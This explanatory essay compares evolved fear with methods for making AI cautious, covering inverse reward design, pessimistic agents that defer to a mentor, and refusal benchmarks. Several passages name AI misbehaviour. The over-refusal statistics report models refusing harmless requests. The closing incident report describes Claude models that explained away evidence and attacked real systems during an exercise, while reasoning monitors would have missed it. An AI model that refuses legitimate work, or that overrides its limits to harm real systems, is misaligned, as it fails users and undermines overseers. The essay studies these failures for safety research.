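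Turner argues that the same problem applies to the genome. People learn the concept of death, and it probably doesn't form at a predictable place in the brain. Genes therefore can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear. They can specify responses to sensory input, because the nerve cells of the eye are in predictable places. Turner accepts that genes could hardwire a detector for cute faces. A commenter on the essay adds that people may be born with a tendency to notice shapes like snakes and spiders, rather than a bias in what they learn to fear, which fits the infant studies.

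As evidence, Turner points to people blind from birth. Their brains develop very different functional areas, so a circuit that could detect the concept of a person only in its usual place would miss it, yet blind people still care about others. Turner initially put the chance that evolution had found some other way to detect such thoughts at less than 4%, then raised it to about 8% and later lowered it to 3%.

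Several readers objected. One proposed that a crude innate detector can become attached to a concept while the brain is learning it. For example, a newly hatched chick follows any large thing that moves nearby, usually its mother, and then learns to recognise her in detail. Chicks sometimes follow a person or a glider instead, as would be expected if the detector is crude. Turner replied that imprinting relies on things the chick can see, and asked what could play that role for something as abstract as being cheated.

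Another reader pointed to signals from inside the body. Animals regulated their internal states before they evolved a cortex, and the cortex learns partly by predicting those states. Thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can therefore set off an old alarm response, even though no gene specifies what a weapon is. Turner agreed that the essay should have said more about this, but wanted evidence that genes can access abstract concepts this way. A third suggestion was that genes could encode something like a few pictures of trees and connect a response to whichever neurons react to them most strongly. Turner considered this possible but unlikely.

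*The heritability of human values* argues against the wider theory that Turner developed with Quintin Pope. It draws on behaviour genetics, the study of how genes contribute to differences between people. Twin studies suggest that genes explain part of the variation in people's biases. Turner replies that mathematical ability is also heritable, although there was little evolutionary pressure to hard-code it. Genes could produce such differences by changing how parts of the brain learn.

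The account based on bodily signals seems the most useful for explaining modern fears, and it fits much of Turner's argument, because learning connects weapons to alarm. If it is right, evolved fear may consist of a few crude detectors, some bodily signals and a learning process that attaches them to whatever predicts harm. There would then be less content to copy than a list of human fears suggests, and the learning process would matter more.

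Designers also have an advantage over genes. Turner's problem arises when a response has to be specified before learning begins. After training, engineers can show a network examples of a hazard and see which parts activate, or describe the hazard in words to a model that has already learned language.

### Copying how animals learn

An AI that learned new fears from a few examples or a warning would not need a complete list of hazards. Sanchez and colleagues' agents, which learned from a demonstrator, are an early attempt at this. Children are a better model for such an AI than rhesus monkeys. The monkeys learned to fear snakes but not flowers from the same frightened performance, and an AI that copied this selectivity would have more trouble learning about unfamiliar hazards. Children learned to fear flowers and snakes about equally well.

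Learning from others can spread mistaken fears as easily as correct ones, and it works only if someone already knows about the danger.

People can fear a skidding car because they expect to be hurt. Similarly, an AI could have built-in caution about broad categories of consequences, such as injury or irreversible damage, instead of particular objects. This could help with hazards that look nothing alike or that nobody has identified yet. However, the system would have to predict consequences correctly, which is hardest in the unfamiliar situations where caution matters most.

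### Inverse reward design and the unseen lava

A designer can also make an agent wary of anything its training did not cover. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a well-known early version of this approach. In its example, an engineer, Alice, programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive into it.

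Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot treat the reward as evidence of what Alice wants. They assume that she probably chose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the training environment. For each set of values, or weights, that she might really hold, the robot asks how good its training behaviour would be:

value in training = (target weight × target squares) + (dirt weight × dirt squares) + (grass weight × grass squares) + (lava weight × lava squares)

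The training environment has no lava squares, so the last term is zero whatever the lava weight is. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from Alice's reward and remains as uncertain about it as it was at the start.

Uncertainty alone does not make the robot careful. Suppose reaching the target is worth 20, each dirt square is worth −1, and the robot assigns equal probability to a lava square being worth −10, 0 or 10. The direct route crosses three dirt squares and one lava square, and a detour crosses eight dirt squares.

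| Value of the lava square | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 7 | 12 |
| 0 | 17 | 12 |
| 10 | 27 | 12 |
| Average | 17 | 12 |
| Worst case | 7 | 12 |

A robot that maximises average reward drives through the lava, while one that maximises worst-case reward goes round it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the worst case, which makes the robot averse to uncertainty itself. The robot doesn't need a prior belief that lava is dangerous, but the values it considers for lava must include some that are bad enough. If they ran only from −4 to 4, the worst-case reward for the direct route would be 13, and the robot would cross.

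In the inverse reward design experiments, the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, while lava made up 5% of the test maps. In the harder versions, the robot received 50 numbers describing each square, none of which specifically indicated lava. Robots that used inverse reward design still entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier could mistake lava for the target, and a robot can't be wary of something unfamiliar when its perception labels it as familiar.

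The method also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as "a giant pot of gold". In the example, if the unknown square were really worth 10, a robot that took the detour would lose 15. In one version, the robot tries to stay where it is when it is very uncertain about every route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would need to be able to ask its designer questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed the method in that direction.

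### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), another older and purely theoretical work, describes an agent designed to ask for help. The agent considers many possible models of how the world works and updates their probabilities as it learns. It takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a set level, β, and then chooses the plan whose worst result among those models is best. The table gives an invented example with three models, two plans and rewards from 0 to 1.

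| World-model | Probability | Reward from a shortcut | Reward from the usual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 7% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C | 3% | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If β is 0.95, the agent considers only A and B, and takes the shortcut because its worst result is 0.8. If β is 0.98, the agent must also consider C, which lowers the shortcut's worst result to 0.1. The agent then prefers the usual route, whose worst result is 0.5.

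The agent can also defer to a mentor, such as a person, who then acts in its place. It defers when it expects the mentor to earn more than its own worst-case reward plus a random amount. If it expects the mentor to earn 0.7 and the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent with a β of 0.98 defers 10% of the time. It always defers if the worst case for every plan is zero.

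Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before, as long as the event is not too complex to detect. Designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it. The proof considers a world-model that matches the real world exactly until the event happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. Until the event happens, no observation can count against this model relative to the true one. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps it under consideration, and the worst case for causing the event is always zero. The probability that the agent respects the precedent is at least

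1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the probability that the agent initially gives the true world-model, and c is how probable the model with the disaster is compared with the true one. If w is 1% and c is 0.1%, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act for a while first can help, because it raises the probability of the true model before the agent takes over.

The guarantee covers good events as well as bad ones, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing a new kind of disaster might also never be the first to cure a disease. The guarantee does not protect against disasters the mentor causes, or against the agent repeating a harmful event that has already happened.

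Cohen and Hutter also proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its chance of deferring falls towards zero, but they gave no upper limit on how long this takes. In a forum post introducing the work, Cohen writes that it is unclear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah comments on the post that the agent might end up always deferring. That would be safe, but the mentor would do all the work.

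The agent also needs far too much computation to run except with very simple models, and the proofs assume that the true world is among the models it considers. A later thesis by Cohen (2023) defends pessimism as a way to build safe agents, provided they measure their own uncertainty well. An agent that overestimates what it knows would not be pessimistic where it should be.

### Whether refusals extend to new hazards

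Developers usually make language models cautious by training them to refuse harmful requests. Recent tests show that this caution is uneven, though they don't establish how far it extends to hazards that were missing from training. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested 121 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. On jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers, a model's scores in its best and worst categories differed by an average of 47 points out of 100, so resistance to one style of attack was a poor predictor of resistance to another. Scores varied much less between categories on ordinary safety tests.

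Deniz and colleagues compare this pattern to overfitting, in which a system learns its training examples too closely to handle new ones. That is plausible, but they tested finished models and did not control the training data. A low score could mean that a hazard was missing from training or that it was harder to recognise. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train similar models with and without one kind of hazard, then test both on it.

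*HazardArena* (2026) tested caution in robots, using a vision-language model as a judge that could stop a robot before it acted. Given pictures and text, the judge caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but no property hazards. Electricity is one of Seligman's examples of a danger that people are poorly prepared to fear, so the judge's ability to catch a hazard evidently doesn't depend on the hazard's evolutionary age. But a broad idea of danger can still omit a whole category of hazards.

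Fine-tuning the robots' own models to refuse hazardous tasks was more effective. One model then completed 4% of them, down from 33%, while its success rate on safe tasks stayed at 36%. Reducing harm therefore does not always make robots less useful, but these averages do not measure how the robots would respond to a kind of hazard left out of the fine-tuning.

Safety training can also make language models refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones (*Blind Refusal*, 2026). In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured both kinds of error in 21 models, many of them small or old. The table shows results for four of these models on a benchmark of requests that look risky.

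| Model | Harmless requests refused | Unsafe answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Llama-3-8B refused to help with a website for debating controversial subjects and to respond to a message from someone who was proud to be Jewish. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that such models react to surface signs of risk rather than to the purpose of a request. Young ground squirrels that are wary of long sticks make a comparable mistake, though this is only an analogy.

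A lower alarm threshold would produce more refusals and fewer unsafe answers. Airavata wrongly refused more requests than Qwen and also gave more unsafe answers, so its main problem was telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Across all 21 models, the two error rates were practically unrelated (correlation −0.03). Deniz and colleagues did find a trade-off between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests (correlation −0.39), but it accounts for only about 15% of the variation between models, and jailbreaks are a different test from openly harmful requests. These models could probably avoid some refusals of harmless requests without giving more unsafe answers.

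### When models explain away the evidence

A system can also receive good evidence that its situation is dangerous and fail to act on it. In the incidents that Anthropic describes, evaluators asked Claude models to retrieve secret information from a target machine in a fictional exercise. The evaluators told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected, and they attacked real systems. Anthropic first thought the models did this because they believed everything was simulated. After further study, it blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing.

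The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic then reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

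Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A warning in words can therefore make a model more cautious, at least if the model gives it enough weight.

These failures may resemble the behavior of pigeons that let an approaching truck come closer after watching it pass safely many times. A model used to simulated exercises might likewise treat a real situation as harmless. But Anthropic could not identify a single cause, and biased reasoning did not become more common during the training it examined. The comparison with prepared fear is even weaker, because nothing in the assessment suggests that the models had a built-in readiness to fear some hazards and not others.

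In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently in a real system. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training. This is evidence that the effects of such training can extend beyond its own examples, although the test measured a known fault rather than a new kind of hazard.

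Outside checks can fail in the same way as the model. Anthropic found that one set of monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Its new live monitors reliably caught these behaviours. Anthropic believes that disconnecting the exercise from the internet, as the evaluators had intended, would have prevented the incidents. This safeguard would not have depended on any model or monitor recognising the danger.
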